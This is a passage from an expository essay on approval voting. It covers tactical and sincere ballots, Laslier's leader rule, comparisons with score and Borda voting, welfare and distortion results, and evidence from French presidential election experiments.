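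Her opinion of the candidates is the same in every row. In the last row she approves c because d is the likely alternative. In the middle row she does not approve b, even though she likes b much more than c, because a might win instead.

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, found an even simpler rule for very large elections. The voter approves every candidate she prefers to the expected leader and none she likes less than the leader. She approves the leader only if she prefers the leader to the expected runner-up. In his model, each vote has a small, independent chance of going unrecorded. As the electorate grows, some near-ties become vastly more likely than others, and any trailing candidate's most likely near-tie is with the leader, so the voter only needs to compare that candidate with the leader. Laslier published a later version as *The Leader Rule*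 (2009).

This result weakens the argument that approvals reflect strength of preference. Under Laslier's rule, a voter's ballot depends only on her ranking and on whom she expects to come first and second. If she ranks the candidates abcd and expects a to come first and b second, she approves only a, whether b is worth 9.9 to her or 0.1. The responsiveness that Brams and colleagues praise is therefore possible only when voters are unsure how others will vote or do not vote tactically.

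The rule does help Condorcet winners. Each voter approves exactly one of the top two candidates, so the leader's total is the number of voters who prefer the leader to the runner-up. Every other candidate's total is the number of voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. If the result matches the expected order, more than half the electorate approves the leader and less than half approves each rival, so the leader beats every rival head-to-head.

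Suppose the nine voters stand for shares of a large electorate, and a first poll counts only favourites. The totals are 4 for a, 3 for b and 2 for c. The bca and cba voters respond by approving both b and c, which changes the totals to 4 for a and 5 each for b and c. Whichever of b and c then takes a slight lead, the next ballots produce 4 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c. The abc voters then drop b, since their favourite is now the runner-up, while the cba voters add b to stop a from winning. The totals settle at 4 for a, 5 for b and 2 for c, so b wins.

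Polls do not always lead to such a settled result. Laslier mentions an example by Brams and Fishburn in which voters' ballots cycle under repeated polling, even though there is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other head-to-head. When there is no Condorcet winner, voters who follow Laslier's rule in response to a predicted clear order of finish cannot produce that same order.

Voters may also have to coordinate. Weber describes an election in which 30 percent of voters value a, b and c at 10, 9 and 0, another 30 percent value them at 9, 10 and 0, and the remaining 40 percent like only c. If everyone in the first two groups approves both a and b, those candidates tie, and each group is tempted to approve only its favorite. If both groups do so, c wins with 40 percent.

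Weber and Roger Myerson looked for outcomes in which voters' expectations and ballots support each other. They found three under approval voting. In one a wins, in another b wins, and in the third all three candidates are roughly tied because a third of the majority approves both a and b. Unlike approval voting, plurality voting also has such an outcome in which c clearly wins. This gives tactical approval voting an advantage over tactical plurality voting here, but Niemi's objection still applies because voters in the majority must guess what the others will do.

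### When the best ballot is insincere

The tactical approval ballots above are all sincere. But in the divided electorate that Brams and Fishburn describe, everyone else approves either a and b or c and d, and a voter with the order abcd does best to approve a and c, skipping b. Suppose she again values the candidates at 10, 7, 4 and 0, and thinks each pair is equally likely to lead the other by ten votes. A fair lottery breaks ties.

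| Her ballot | Value if a and b lead | Value if c and d lead | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| a and b | 8.5 | 2 | 5.25 |
| a, b and c | 8.5 | 4 | 6.25 |
| a and c | 10 | 4 | 7 |

The simple threshold rule fails here because b's only close race is with a, while c's only close race is with d. Weber gives a condition that rules this out. For any two candidates, the ratio of their chances of being in a close race with a third must be the same whoever the third is. If this holds, a voter's best ballot never skips a candidate she prefers to one she approves. The condition is plausible when she knows only roughly how popular each candidate is, but less so when candidates run as pairs or slates.

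With more information, the voter may also find that a sincere ballot is best. If she knew that a and b were ahead, she could approve a alone. If she knew that c and d were ahead, she could approve a, b and c. In *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting*, Endriss asked whether a voter with a strict ranking who knows exactly how everyone else has voted always has a sincere ballot that does as well as any other. The answer depends on how she compares ties.

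Suppose the other voters have given a and c 9 approvals each, and b and d 10 each. If she approves only a, then a, b and d tie. If she approves a and b, with or without c, then b wins. She can produce a four-way tie only with the insincere ballot for a and c.

If a fair lottery breaks ties, that ballot is never her only best choice. Adding c to the tie between a, b and d helps her only if c is worth more to her than the average of those three. In that case c is also worth more than the average of all four, and b is worth more than c, so she would do better to elect b outright.

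Endriss proved that if a fair lottery breaks ties, a fully informed voter who maximises her expected value always has a sincere ballot that is at least as good for her as any other. The same is true if she judges a tie only by its best member, only by its worst, by both, or by its middle member or members.

Under some other tie-breaking rules, a voter's best ballot can be insincere. Suppose b and d each lead a and c by one vote before she votes, and a chair will break any tie. She values a, b, c and d at 10, 6, 4 and 0, and thinks the chair's ranking is equally likely to be abcd or cdab. If she approves a and c, all four candidates tie and the chair chooses a or c, for an expected value of 7. This ballot is insincere because it leaves out b, whom she prefers to c. Approving only a leads to a or d, for an expected value of 5, and approving b as well elects b, worth 6. The insincere ballot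 is best because adding c to a vote for a removes d's chance of being chosen.

Having several sincere ballots to choose from can reduce a voter's incentive to vote insincerely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that under any non-dictatorial ranked method in which at least three candidates can win, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking. Endriss points out in *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* that an approval voter who could gain from an insincere ballot can often do just as well by switching to a different sincere one.

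Weber gives an example of a voter who values candidates a, b and c at 10, 5 and 0. She thinks that a close race would have a 70 percent chance of being between a and b, 20 percent between a and c, and 10 percent between b and c. Under the Borda count, her best ballot ranks b last, below c, even though she prefers b to c. Her best approval ballot is also tactical, but it is sincere because it approves only a, her favorite.

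### Would a finer scale help?

On a score ballot, a voter gives each candidate a number, say from 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. Someone who values four candidates at 10, 7, 4 and 0 could report those values without needing a threshold. Defenders of approval voting can reply that a tactical voter would use only 0 and 10, so the numbers in between add nothing.

The reasoning follows from the close-race rule. In a large election, each extra point for a candidate changes the voter's expected result by about the same amount. If the first point helps her, so will the rest, and the same is true if it hurts her. She should therefore give 10 to everyone above her threshold and 0 to everyone below it.

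If all close races are equally likely, the value to this voter of giving a candidate one point is proportional to the sum of the differences between that candidate's value and each of the others'. This sum is 19 for a, 7 for b, −5 for c and −21 for d, in units that depend on how likely a close race is. Her honest scores of 10, 7, 4 and 0 are therefore worth 190 + 49 − 20 = 219. Scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 are worth 190 + 70 = 260, and they have the same effect as approving a and b on a ballot where each approval counts for ten points.

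Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, generalized this reasoning into a theorem about methods that add up points. They call a ballot extremal if it gives at least two candidates different points and is not a mixture of other available ballots. Two methods are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same apart from a change of scale. Score voting and approval voting meet this condition, so every stable outcome under one has a counterpart under the other.

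The result does not hold for small electorates, where one point may matter more than the next. Suppose a voter values a, b and c at 10, 6 and 0 and can give each candidate 0, 1 or 2 points. She gives a 2 points and c 0. She thinks the other voters' scores are equally likely to leave a and b tied at 10 points with c far behind, or b and c tied at 10 points with a far behind. If she gives b 1 point, a wins in the first case and b wins in the second, for an expected value of 8. Giving b 0 points would leave b and c tied in the second case and lower the expected value to 6.5. Giving b 2 points would leave a and b tied in the first case and lower it to 7. She does best by giving b the middle score, which an approval ballot does not offer.

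Even in a large election, the defence requires voters to care only about who wins. Someone who wants to show moderate support for a losing candidate could use a score of 4 to do so. The defence also requires voters to reach corresponding outcomes under both methods. When several outcomes are stable, as in the election with a divided majority, the theorem does not determine which one voters will reach.

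The most demanding condition is that all voters are tactical. An honest voter with the values 10, 7, 4 and 0 puts three points between b and c on a score ballot, while a tactical voter with the same values puts ten points between them. If the electorate contains both, the tactical voter has more influence on that comparison. Approval ballots would remove this inequality, but they would prevent the honest voter from reporting how far apart b and c are.

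This defence is hard to combine with the claim that approvals convey strength of preference. It assumes tactical voters, who in a large election with informative polls would follow Laslier's rule and base their approvals on their rankings and the polls. An approval ballot would then lose nothing compared with a score ballot, because neither would record how strongly these voters feel.

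## How much information and welfare an approval ballot loses

A tactical voter in a large election may lose nothing by having only two categories, but an honest voter who sorts candidates into more than two tiers loses some information. How much this matters depends on whether one measures the missing information, its effect on voters in an average election, or the most harm it could do.

### Counting ballots and pairs

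A voter either approves or does not approve each of m candidates, so there are 2ᵐ possible approval ballots. She can rank the same candidates without ties in m! = m × (m − 1) × ... × 1 ways. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, and the number of bits a ballot can carry is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible ballots.

| Candidates | Approval ballots | Bits | Strict rankings | Bits |
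|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 120 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

Endriss points out that with more than three candidates there are more rankings than approval ballots, so a voter could not always convey her full ranking through her ticks, even with an agreed code.

Even with three candidates, voters can have more preference orders than approval ballots can distinguish. Brams and Fishburn count 13 orders when ties are allowed. Seven of these have at most two tiers, which matches the number of approval ballots that differ in effect, since a blank ballot and a full one have the same effect. The other six are strict rankings, and a voter with one of them has to cast the same ballot as a voter with a two-tier order.

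Another measure of a ballot's information is the number of candidate pairs it orders. A voter who approves j of m candidates places each of those j above each of the other m − j, which orders j(m − j) of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs. With ten candidates, approving one orders 9 of the 45 pairs, approving three orders 21, and approving five orders 25, the most possible. With many candidates, even the most informative approval ballot orders only slightly more than half the pairs.

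A ranking orders every pair of candidates but does not show where the voter's approval threshold lies, so neither ballot can be worked out from the other. With ten candidates, the threshold can fall in any of eleven places, and a ballot that recorded both the ranking and the threshold would need about 25.3 bits.

Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007), in *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory*, describe each voter by a ranking and a cutoff. They compared approval voting with methods that award fixed points for each place in a ranking, such as the Borda count. They proved that with three or more candidates, for any result under approval voting and any result under the other method, some electorate produces both.

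With as few as twelve voters, approval totals can rank three candidates in the reverse of their Borda order. Suppose five voters rank the candidates acb, four bca and three cba, and each approves only their favourite. The approval totals are 5 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, while the Borda totals are 10 for a, 11 for b and 15 for c. The theorem shows that such electorates exist, but not how often they occur.

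### A hidden majority

Suppose five voters approve a and b, two approve only a, and one approves only b. Candidate a wins by 7 approvals to 6. The ballots do not show which of the two the first five voters prefer:

| What the five voters think | Prefer a | Prefer b | Approval winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| They like a and b equally | 2 | 1 | a |
| They all prefer a | 7 | 1 | a |
| They all prefer b | 2 | 6 | a |

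In the last row, three-quarters of the voters prefer b, yet a wins. Everyone has voted sincerely, and nobody counting the ballots could tell that most voters preferred b. If each of the five were equally likely to prefer either candidate, independently of the others, a majority would prefer b in 6 of the 32 possible cases, and the voters would split 4 to 4 in another 10.

The majority margin between a and b can differ from the difference in their approvals by at most one vote for each voter who approves both or neither. Here the difference is 1 and five voters approve both, so a's margin over b lies between −4 and 6. An election official can calculate this range from the ballots to check whether a majority might prefer b even though a has more approvals.

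Ranked ballots can hide information too, because they don't record how many voters accept each candidate, as Sanver's example showed. If 51 voters accept both a and b but slightly prefer b, and another 50 accept only a, a method that uses only the rankings would normally elect b, even though all 101 voters accept a.

In *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules*, Pierczyński and Skowron (2019) measured the gap between the number of voters who accept the most widely accepted candidate and the number who accept the winner under a ranked method, as a share of the electorate. For every ranked method, this gap can reach about half the electorate, even when there is a Condorcet winner. With m candidates, it can reach (m − 1)/m of the electorate under plurality voting and the Borda count, or 90 percent with ten candidates.

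### The average election

The examples so far were chosen for their bad outcomes. Finding the average loss requires an assumption about how much voters value the candidates. Weber assumes that the electorate is large and that each voter's value for each candidate is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The "effectiveness" of a voting system is (A − C)/(B − C), where A is the average value to voters of the elected candidate, B is that of the best candidate, and C is that of a candidate picked at random. It measures the share of the possible gain over random choice that the system achieves.

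Suppose first that every voter approves all candidates worth more than 1/2 to her. The effectiveness of approval voting then equals the correlation between a tick, counted as 1 or 0, and the value behind it:

- A value has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12.
- A tick has mean 1/2 and variance 1/4.
- An approved candidate is worth 3/4 on average, so the mean of tick × value is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8.
- The covariance is 3/8 − 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.
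- The correlation is (1/8) / √(1/12 × 1/4) = √3/2, or about 0.87.

In a large electorate, each candidate's total approvals and total value are close to normally distributed, and the correlation between them is the same as for a single voter, 0.87. A candidate whose approvals are one standard deviation above the mean therefore has an expected total value 0.87 standard deviations above the mean. The most approved candidate is expected to be as many standard deviations above the mean in approvals as the best candidate is in value. Electing the most approved candidate thus achieves 87 percent of the possible gain over picking a candidate at random, however many candidates there are.

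With 10,000 voters and five candidates, a random candidate has an expected total value of 5,000, the best one about 5,034 and the approval winner about 5,029. The 87 percent is approval voting's share of a possible gain of less than 1 percent. The differences are small because voters' opinions in the model are independent of one another, which leaves all candidates almost equally popular.

The figure also depends on where voters put their thresholds. If they approve candidates worth more than t, the correlation is √3 × √(t(1 − t)). This is highest at t = 1/2 and falls to 0.52 at t = 0.9, when voters approve only one candidate in ten on average. If thresholds vary from voter to voter independently of their values, the formula uses the average of t(1 − t). Thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1 give an effectiveness of 71 percent.

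Weber assumed that voters know nothing about one another's intentions, so each sets her approval threshold at the average value she gives the candidates. For three candidates, he found an effectiveness of 75 percent for plurality voting, 86.6 percent for the Borda count and 87.5 percent for approval voting. His article gives no approval figure for more candidates, but the correlation method can be used to calculate one. When ticks and values are both measured relative to each voter's own averages, the effectiveness for m candidates, where m is at least three, is (3m − 2) / (2√((3m − 1)(m − 1))).

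| Candidates | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 87.5% | 86.6% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 87.0% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 64.5% | 86.9% | 91.3% |
| 10 | 49.8% | 86.7% | 95.3% |
| Limit for very many | 0% | 86.6% | 100% |

Approval voting loses much less welfare than plurality voting, and the difference grows with the number of candidates. With three candidates, it also does slightly better than the Borda count, even though an approval ballot leaves one of the three pairs unordered. The ballot shows whether a voter values her second choice above or below the midpoint between the other two candidates, while the Borda count always places that candidate exactly at the midpoint.

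A ballot that records both the ranking and the threshold is more effective than a ballot that records only one of them. Weber describes a system for three candidates in which a voter gives 4 points to her first choice, 0 to her last, and either 3 or 1 to the one in between. Its effectiveness is 90.1 percent.

The number of candidates a voter approves is part of the information on an approval ballot. endolith's *Some quotes from Weber (1978) "Comparison of Public Choice Systems"* reproduces Weber's earlier figures for a system in which everyone must vote for half the candidates. With four candidates, its effectiveness is 80 percent, compared with 87 percent when voters choose how many to approve. The freedom to choose, which Niemi criticised, can therefore improve the result, at least when voters use it as this model assumes.

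The transcription also covers small electorates. With three candidates, the Borda count produces slightly more value than approval voting when there are three to five voters, and slightly less when there are ten or more.

In a two-candidate election, every system in the table achieves 81.6 percent, because self-interested voters always support the candidate they prefer, however slight the preference. If voters instead approved only the candidates they valued above 1/2, the figure would be 86.6 percent. Voters who placed both candidates on the same side of 1/2 would give up their influence. They tend to see little difference between the candidates, so this would help the electorate as a whole, though not those voters themselves.

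These results depend heavily on the assumption that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely. That assumption favors the Borda count, because with many candidates a voter's ranking then almost reveals her values. If values follow a normal distribution, approving every candidate worth more than the mean has an effectiveness of 80 percent, while the Borda count approaches 98 percent as the number of candidates grows. If every candidate is worth either 0 or 1 to each voter, an approval ballot records her values exactly, and approval voting has an effectiveness of 100 percent.

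Merrill (1988), in *Making Multicandidate Elections More Democratic*, estimated the same kind of measure by simulating elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. Accurate Democracy's *Comparison of Voting Systems* reproduces his results. In some simulations, he chose voters' values for candidates at random, as Weber did. In others, he gave voters and candidates positions on two or four issues, and a voter valued a candidate more the closer their positions were.

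| Simulated electorate | Plurality | Approval | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Positions, candidates as spread out as voters | 64% to 93% | 96% to 98% | 98% to 99% |
| Positions, candidates half as spread out | −1% to 52% | 95% to 98% | 96% to 99% |

With random values, Merrill's figures are higher than Weber's for all three methods, so comparing methods within one set of figures is safer than comparing across the two. In both sets, with five candidates, the Borda count is a few points ahead of approval voting, and plurality voting is far behind. When voters have positions on issues, the Borda count's lead over approval voting shrinks to one or two points. Plurality voting does worst when the candidates cluster near the centre, because they split the moderate vote and a candidate at the edge can win. In one such case, it did slightly worse than picking a winner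 at random.

Accurate Democracy objects that measuring every method against a random candidate exaggerates the differences between methods. The totals of 5,029 and 5,034 above illustrate this. But the random candidate is a useful baseline, since an election that did no better would be pointless.

In *The relative efficiency of approval and Condorcet voting procedures*, Merrill and Tideman (1991) later used the "feeling thermometer" scores that Americans gave candidates in presidential election surveys from 1972 to 1984 as measures of how much respondents valued each candidate. Approval winners and winners under a Condorcet method had very similar average scores, while plurality winners scored significantly lower. The respondents had not filled in approval ballots, so Merrill and Tideman had to try several hypotheses about whom they would have approved.

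### The worst case

Computer scientists often ask what a voting rule can guarantee when nothing is known about how voters' values are distributed. They usually measure this by the rule's distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of the best candidate's total value to the winner's. The maximum covers every set of ballots and all the values that voters might have had when they cast them. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always elects the best candidate.

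Researchers often require each voter's values to add up to 1, so that one voter's large numbers don't swamp everyone else's. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) uses this assumption to study ballots with a common threshold. The organisers set the threshold before the vote, and each voter approves every candidate whose value to her is at least that high.

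Suppose there are ten candidates, the threshold is 0.1, and every voter approves only a and b. The ballots are identical for a and b, so suppose the rule elects a. Every voter might value b at 0.9 and a at 0.1, which would make b nine times as good, so the distortion is at least 9. If the rule elects b, the same example works with the names swapped.

Lowering the threshold to 0.05 makes this worse, because b may now be worth 0.95 and a only 0.05, a ratio of 19. Raising it to 0.2 can leave every ballot blank, as happens when all voters value nine candidates at 1/9 each and the tenth at 0. The rule might then elect the tenth candidate, so the distortion has no upper limit. Latifian and colleagues proved that with m candidates and a single winner, no threshold brings the distortion of a deterministic rule (one that does not use chance) below m − 2.

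A suitable threshold comes within a constant factor of this limit. Suppose n voters each approve every candidate they value at 1/(2m) or more, where m is the number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. The voters' values for all the candidates add up to n, so the best candidate's total, S, is at least n/m. Voters who do not approve the best candidate contribute less than n/(2m) to that total, which is at most half of S. Voters who do approve the best candidate therefore contribute at least S/2, and since nobody values a candidate at more than 1, there are at least S/2 of these voters. The winner has at least as many approvals, each worth at least 1/(2m), so its total value is at least S/(4m). The distortion is therefore at most 4m.

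A randomised rule, which may choose the winner by lottery, does better. Its distortion is the best candidate's value, S, divided by the winner's expected value. Latifian and colleagues set the approval threshold at 1/√m, then elect either the most approved candidate or a random one, each with probability 1/2. The most approved candidate is worth at least S/√m − n/m, and a random one is worth n/m on average. The mean of the two is at least S/(2√m), so the distortion is at most 2√m. With 100 candidates, this bound is 20, compared with 400 for the deterministic rule.

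A ballot with t thresholds sorts the candidates into t + 1 grades. As thresholds are added, the distortion for m candidates falls to at most 2(2m)^(1/t) under the deterministic rule and 2m^(1/(t+1)) under the randomised one. About log₂ m thresholds are enough to keep the distortion below a constant that does not depend on m. For 100 candidates, this means seven thresholds, or eight grades.

Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, give the corresponding results for strict rankings when each voter's values add up to 1. The table shows the best that any rule can guarantee for a single winner, ignoring constant factors in the first two rows:

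| Ballot | Deterministic rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | order m² | order √m |
| One common threshold | order m | order √m |
| ⌈log₂ m⌉ common thresholds | at most 8 | at most 4 |

For a deterministic rule, a single threshold gives a better guarantee than a full ranking. An example with ten candidates and 90 voters shows the problem with rankings. Nine groups of ten voters each have a different favourite, and everyone ranks the tenth candidate, x, second. If the rule elects x, every voter may value their favourite at 1 and x at 0, so the distortion has no limit. If the rule elects one group's favourite, the ten voters in that group may value all the candidates at 0.1, while the other 80 value their own favourite and x at 0.5 each. The winner's total value is then 1, while x's is 41.

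Therefore, with ten candidates, no deterministic rule for ranked ballots can guarantee a distortion below 41. Approval voting with a threshold of 1/20 guarantees a distortion of at most 40. In the second version of the example, all 90 voters would approve x at that threshold, and x would win easily.

With lotteries, the two ballots are equally good up to a constant factor. Ebadian and colleagues found the first rule for rankings that achieves order √m, using committees on which as many voters as possible have someone they rank highly. Few countries would choose a president by lottery, but the probabilities can also represent shares of a budget or of time.

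Their rule has the same distortion when each candidate is worth either 0 or 1 to each voter, and they proved that no rule using only strict rankings can do better. In this case, approval voting with truthful ballots would always elect the best candidate. Requiring a voter with two-tier preferences to rank candidates she likes equally can therefore lower welfare, because the ranking does not show where her upper tier ends.

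The worst-case guarantee depends on what a ballot asks as well as on how many bits it carries. For 100 candidates, a strict ranking carries about 525 bits, a ballot with one threshold 100 and a ballot with eight grades 300, yet both threshold ballots give a deterministic rule a better guarantee than the ranking does. Ebadian and colleagues also report a result by Mandal and others on the least information that any kind of ballot needs to achieve a given distortion. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, a deterministic rule choosing among m candidates needs about m/d bits from each voter to achieve a distortion of d, and a randomised rule needs about m/d³.

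### Thresholds that voters set themselves

On an ordinary approval ballot, voters set their own thresholds for approval. Under the deterministic rule of Latifian and colleagues, each voter in a ten-candidate race would instead approve every candidate who accounts for at least a twentieth of the total value she sees in all ten. Their bounds on distortion hold only if all voters use that threshold. If voters set their own, everyone may sincerely approve both a and b while valuing b at nearly 1 and a at nearly 0. The two candidates then tie, a may win, and the distortion has no upper limit.

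Pierczyński and Skowron studied self-chosen thresholds in a different model, where voters and candidates are points in a space and a voter is worse off the farther away the winner is. Each voter approves every candidate within a certain distance, called her approval radius. Distortion here is the winner's total distance from the voters divided by the best candidate's total distance.

If voters can choose any radius, the distortion can again be infinite. Suppose all voters are at the same point as b, and a is some distance away. If they all approve both, a may win the tie, even though b is at distance zero from every voter. But for any positions of voters and candidates, some choice of radii elects the best candidate. With the same opinions and equally sincere ballots, approval voting can therefore do perfectly or arbitrarily badly, depending on how many candidates voters approve.

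Guarantees return if all voters have the same radius. They then depend on the share of voters who approve the best candidate:

| Share approving the best candidate | Distortion at most |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9 |
| 25% to 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 5 |
| 90% | 11 |

In this model, 3 is also the best guarantee that any deterministic rule can give with ranked ballots. If voters approve too few candidates, the best one may get hardly any votes, and if they approve too many, a much worse one may get just as many. Election organisers cannot aim for the middle of the table because they do not know who the best candidate is. Even if they knew everyone's position and could set the common radius, they could still miss it, because a small change in the radius can add many approvals at once. For that case, Pierczyński and Skowron guarantee only that some radius keeps the ratio to 11/3 or less.

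## How voters actually fill in approval ballots

To find out whether a voter has two tiers, researchers need something more detailed in addition to her approval ballot, such as a grade for every candidate. A two-tier voter would give about the same grade to every candidate she approves, and a lower grade, also about the same, to all the others.

Suppose two voters mark six candidates out of 20, and each approves her top three:

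| | Marks for approved candidates | Marks for the others |
|---|---|---|
| First voter | 18, 17, 16 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Second voter | 18, 14, 10 | 8, 4, 0 |

The first voter comes close to having two tiers. Her lowest approved candidate is 14 points above her highest unapproved one, while neighbouring candidates within each group are only 1 point apart. For the second voter, the gap between the groups is 2 points, which is smaller than any gap within them. A simple measure of this difference is the share of the variation in a voter's marks (the sum of squared distances from the average) that remains within the two groups. It is 1 percent for the first voter and 30 percent for the second, and would be zero for a voter with exactly two tiers.

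Grades can overstate or understate the distinctions a voter makes between candidates. Someone who hardly distinguishes between two candidates may still give them 17 and 16, and a tactical voter may give the top grade to several candidates she does not like equally. Rankings without ties are a worse guide because they force voters to make distinctions. PrefLib's *Vote Pluriel* (2025) contains 8,078 approval ballots and 8,073 rankings from an online experiment during the 2012 French presidential election. Participants in the experiment had to rank at least three candidates, so the ranking of someone who liked three equally would wrongly suggest several tiers of preference.

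### Approvals and grades in French presidential elections

French researchers have tested alternative ballots at presidential elections since 2002 through the *Voter Autrement* ("voting differently") project. At some polling stations, people who have just cast their official vote can fill in an experimental ballot that does not count, and others take part online. *Voter Autrement 2017 for the French Presidential Election* reports 6,358 participants at polling stations and 37,739 online, the most of any round for which this report has figures. Participation is voluntary, so the samples do not mirror the electorate unless researchers correct for this.

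The 2022 round included a survey that comes close to the ideal test. *Dataset Description*, by Lebon, Baujard and colleagues, reports that 1,972 people from a representative online sample cast approval ballots in the ten days before the first round. Of these, 1,002 then graded the candidates from −1 to 4 on a score ballot. The other 970 used majority judgement, in which voters give each candidate one of six verbal grades and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. Participants also rated their "sincere" opinion of the candidates from 0 to 20.

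One could use these data to calculate the variation within each participant's two groups and count how many people come close to having two tiers. The dataset's description does not give this count. The marks out of 20 suit this purpose better than the experimental votes because participants were asked for their opinions, and skipped candidates were left blank. On the other two ballots, a skipped candidate receives the lowest grade, so "no opinion" looks the same as strong dislike.

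Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2025), in *2022 French Presidential Election*, found that the same candidate would have won under the official method, approval voting, grading and majority judgement. The order of the other candidates was also fairly stable between the official vote and two of the three alternatives, which was unusual for these experiments. This is reassuring about the result but gives little information about voters' tiers, because a candidate with a large enough lead can win under many methods even if approval ballots leave out most of what voters think.

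*Voter Autrement 2022* (Igersheim, 2022) reports on a second 2022 experiment, held at two polling stations in Strasbourg, where 933 of the 1,909 people who voted took part. Each participant received an approval ballot and, at random, either a grading ballot or a majority-judgement ballot. The 864 usable approval ballots contain 2,453 approvals of the 12 candidates, or about 2.8 per ballot.

Igersheim published totals for each candidate, from which one can compare approvals with grades:

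| Candidate | Approved | Graded 4 | Graded 2 or more | Judged at least "fairly good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon | 63% | 28% | 63% | 63% |
| Yannick Jadot | 45% | 11% | 45% | 48% |
| Emmanuel Macron | 38% | 14% | 36% | 36% |
| Philippe Poutou | 29% | 9% | 32% | 32% |
| Anne Hidalgo | 26% | 4% | 30% | 28% |
| Marine Le Pen | 10% | 4% | 11% | 11% |

On either scale, the share of voters who approved a candidate is close to the share who gave that candidate one of the three best grades. This is also roughly true of the six candidates left out of the table. One would expect this if voters typically set their approval thresholds at the middle of the scale. If they did, 38 percent of approvals went to candidates graded 2, 33 percent to candidates graded 3, and 29 percent to candidates graded 4.

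Even without that assumption, most approvals must have gone to candidates graded below 4, the top grade. On average, voters gave a 4 to fewer than one candidate but approved nearly three. If the people who graded candidates approved as many as everyone else, at least two-thirds of their approvals went to candidates they graded below 4.

These figures make it unlikely that approval means "as good as possible" to most voters, but they do not rule out two-tier preferences. Two voters might each have only two tiers, with one grading every candidate she approves 4 and the other grading every candidate she approves 2. Totals across such voters would still show approvals spread over several grades. Individual ballots are needed to distinguish this from the case where a single voter approves candidates she grades 4, 3 and 2.

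The grades do provide evidence about tactics. A tactical voter in a large election would use only −1 and 4, for the same reasons that defenders of approval voting give for saying a finer scale adds nothing. In Strasbourg, about 47 percent of all grades were between those extremes, so at least 47 percent of voters used an intermediate grade. But the ballots did not count, so participants had nothing to gain from tactics and might grade differently in a binding election.

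Mélenchon came first at these polling stations in the official vote and under all three experimental methods. Other candidates' ranks changed more. Le Pen came third in the official vote, but ninth by approvals, tenth by grades and eleventh under majority judgement. Some of these changes may be due to who took part in the experiment, since more than half of the voters did not.

Participants did not clearly prefer a finer scale. Among those who tried both approval and grading, 26 percent preferred approval, 25.5 percent preferred grading and 26 percent liked both. Most of the others preferred the official method or liked neither alternative.

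### Voters who skip the middle

Approval ballots can also show which candidates voters group together. In *Ce que le vote par approbation révèle des préférences des électeurs français* (2016), Lebon, Baujard and colleagues studied 1,289 ballots from five polling stations in Strasbourg, Saint-Etienne and Louvigny, near Caen, during the 2012 presidential election. After weighting the ballots to match the official result, they found that 25 percent of voters approved only one candidate. The 959 ballots with several approvals averaged 3.06 each, so the average for all voters was about 2.5.

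Researchers wanted to know whether a left–right line would emerge from the approvals alone. For any order of the candidates, they counted the unapproved candidates between approved ones on each ballot. Suppose three voters approve {A, C, D}, {B, D} and {A, D}. In the order A, B, C, D, the first ballot skips one candidate, the second skips one and the third skips two, four in total. In the order C, A, D, B, no ballot skips anyone, so that order fits these voters perfectly.

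With nine candidates there are 181,440 orders to try, counting an order and its mirror image as one. The best-fitting order was a familiar left–right line, from the far-left candidate Nathalie Arthaud through the centrist François Bayrou to Le Pen and Nicolas Dupont-Aignan on the right. Even so, 39 percent of the ballots with several approvals left out at least one candidate who stood between two approved ones on this line.

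On a quarter of these ballots, voters approved candidates from both the left and the right, with Bayrou counted as neither. Of the voters who approved Le Pen and at least one other candidate, 32 percent approved the Socialist François Hollande. Thirty-three percent of men approved candidates on both sides, compared with 21 percent of women.

The 39 percent includes voters who skipped someone within their own camp, such as those who approved Hollande and the Green candidate Eva Joly but not Mélenchon, who is between them on the line. The 25 percent includes voters who also approved Bayrou. So neither figure is the share of voters who approved both sides and rejected everyone in the middle, although Lebon and colleagues describe that pattern as widespread.

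If voters cared only about how close candidates were to them on a left–right line, and approved everyone within some distance, they would never skip a candidate who stood between two they approved. Many voters did, so they must have cared about something else, such as a second political issue, a candidate's personality or a wish to protest against the governing parties. This is not evidence for or against two-tier preferences, because a two-tier voter's upper tier can contain any candidates, and a voter with nine tiers can also have a ranking that does not follow the line.

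The one-name ballots are harder to interpret. A voter might mark only Sarkozy because she finds everyone else unacceptable, because she wants to help him against a rival she also likes, or because she is used to marking one name. Sarkozy received 41 percent of these ballots, Le Pen 23 percent and Hollande 19 percent, while the four minor candidates received about 1 percent each.

Some evidence suggests that voters did not choose whom to approve mainly for tactical reasons. Under Laslier's rule for tactical voters, a voter whose favourite is the expected leader approves only that candidate. Hollande led the official first round with 29 percent, but ballots approving only him made up about 5 percent of the weighted sample. If voters expected him to lead, many of his supporters approved more candidates than the rule allows. Some people who voted for him officially may have preferred another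 candidate, which would explain part of the difference.

Baujard and Lebon (2020), in *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, used 3,853 ballots from 13 polling stations in four cities. They again found a left–right line, but this time younger voters followed it less than older voters did, and conformity did not vary with gender. They interpret a voter's approved candidates as "an indifference class within the set of acceptable candidates". This interpretation makes the two-tier assumption for at least the upper tier, which approvals alone cannot confirm.

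### When the same people also rank

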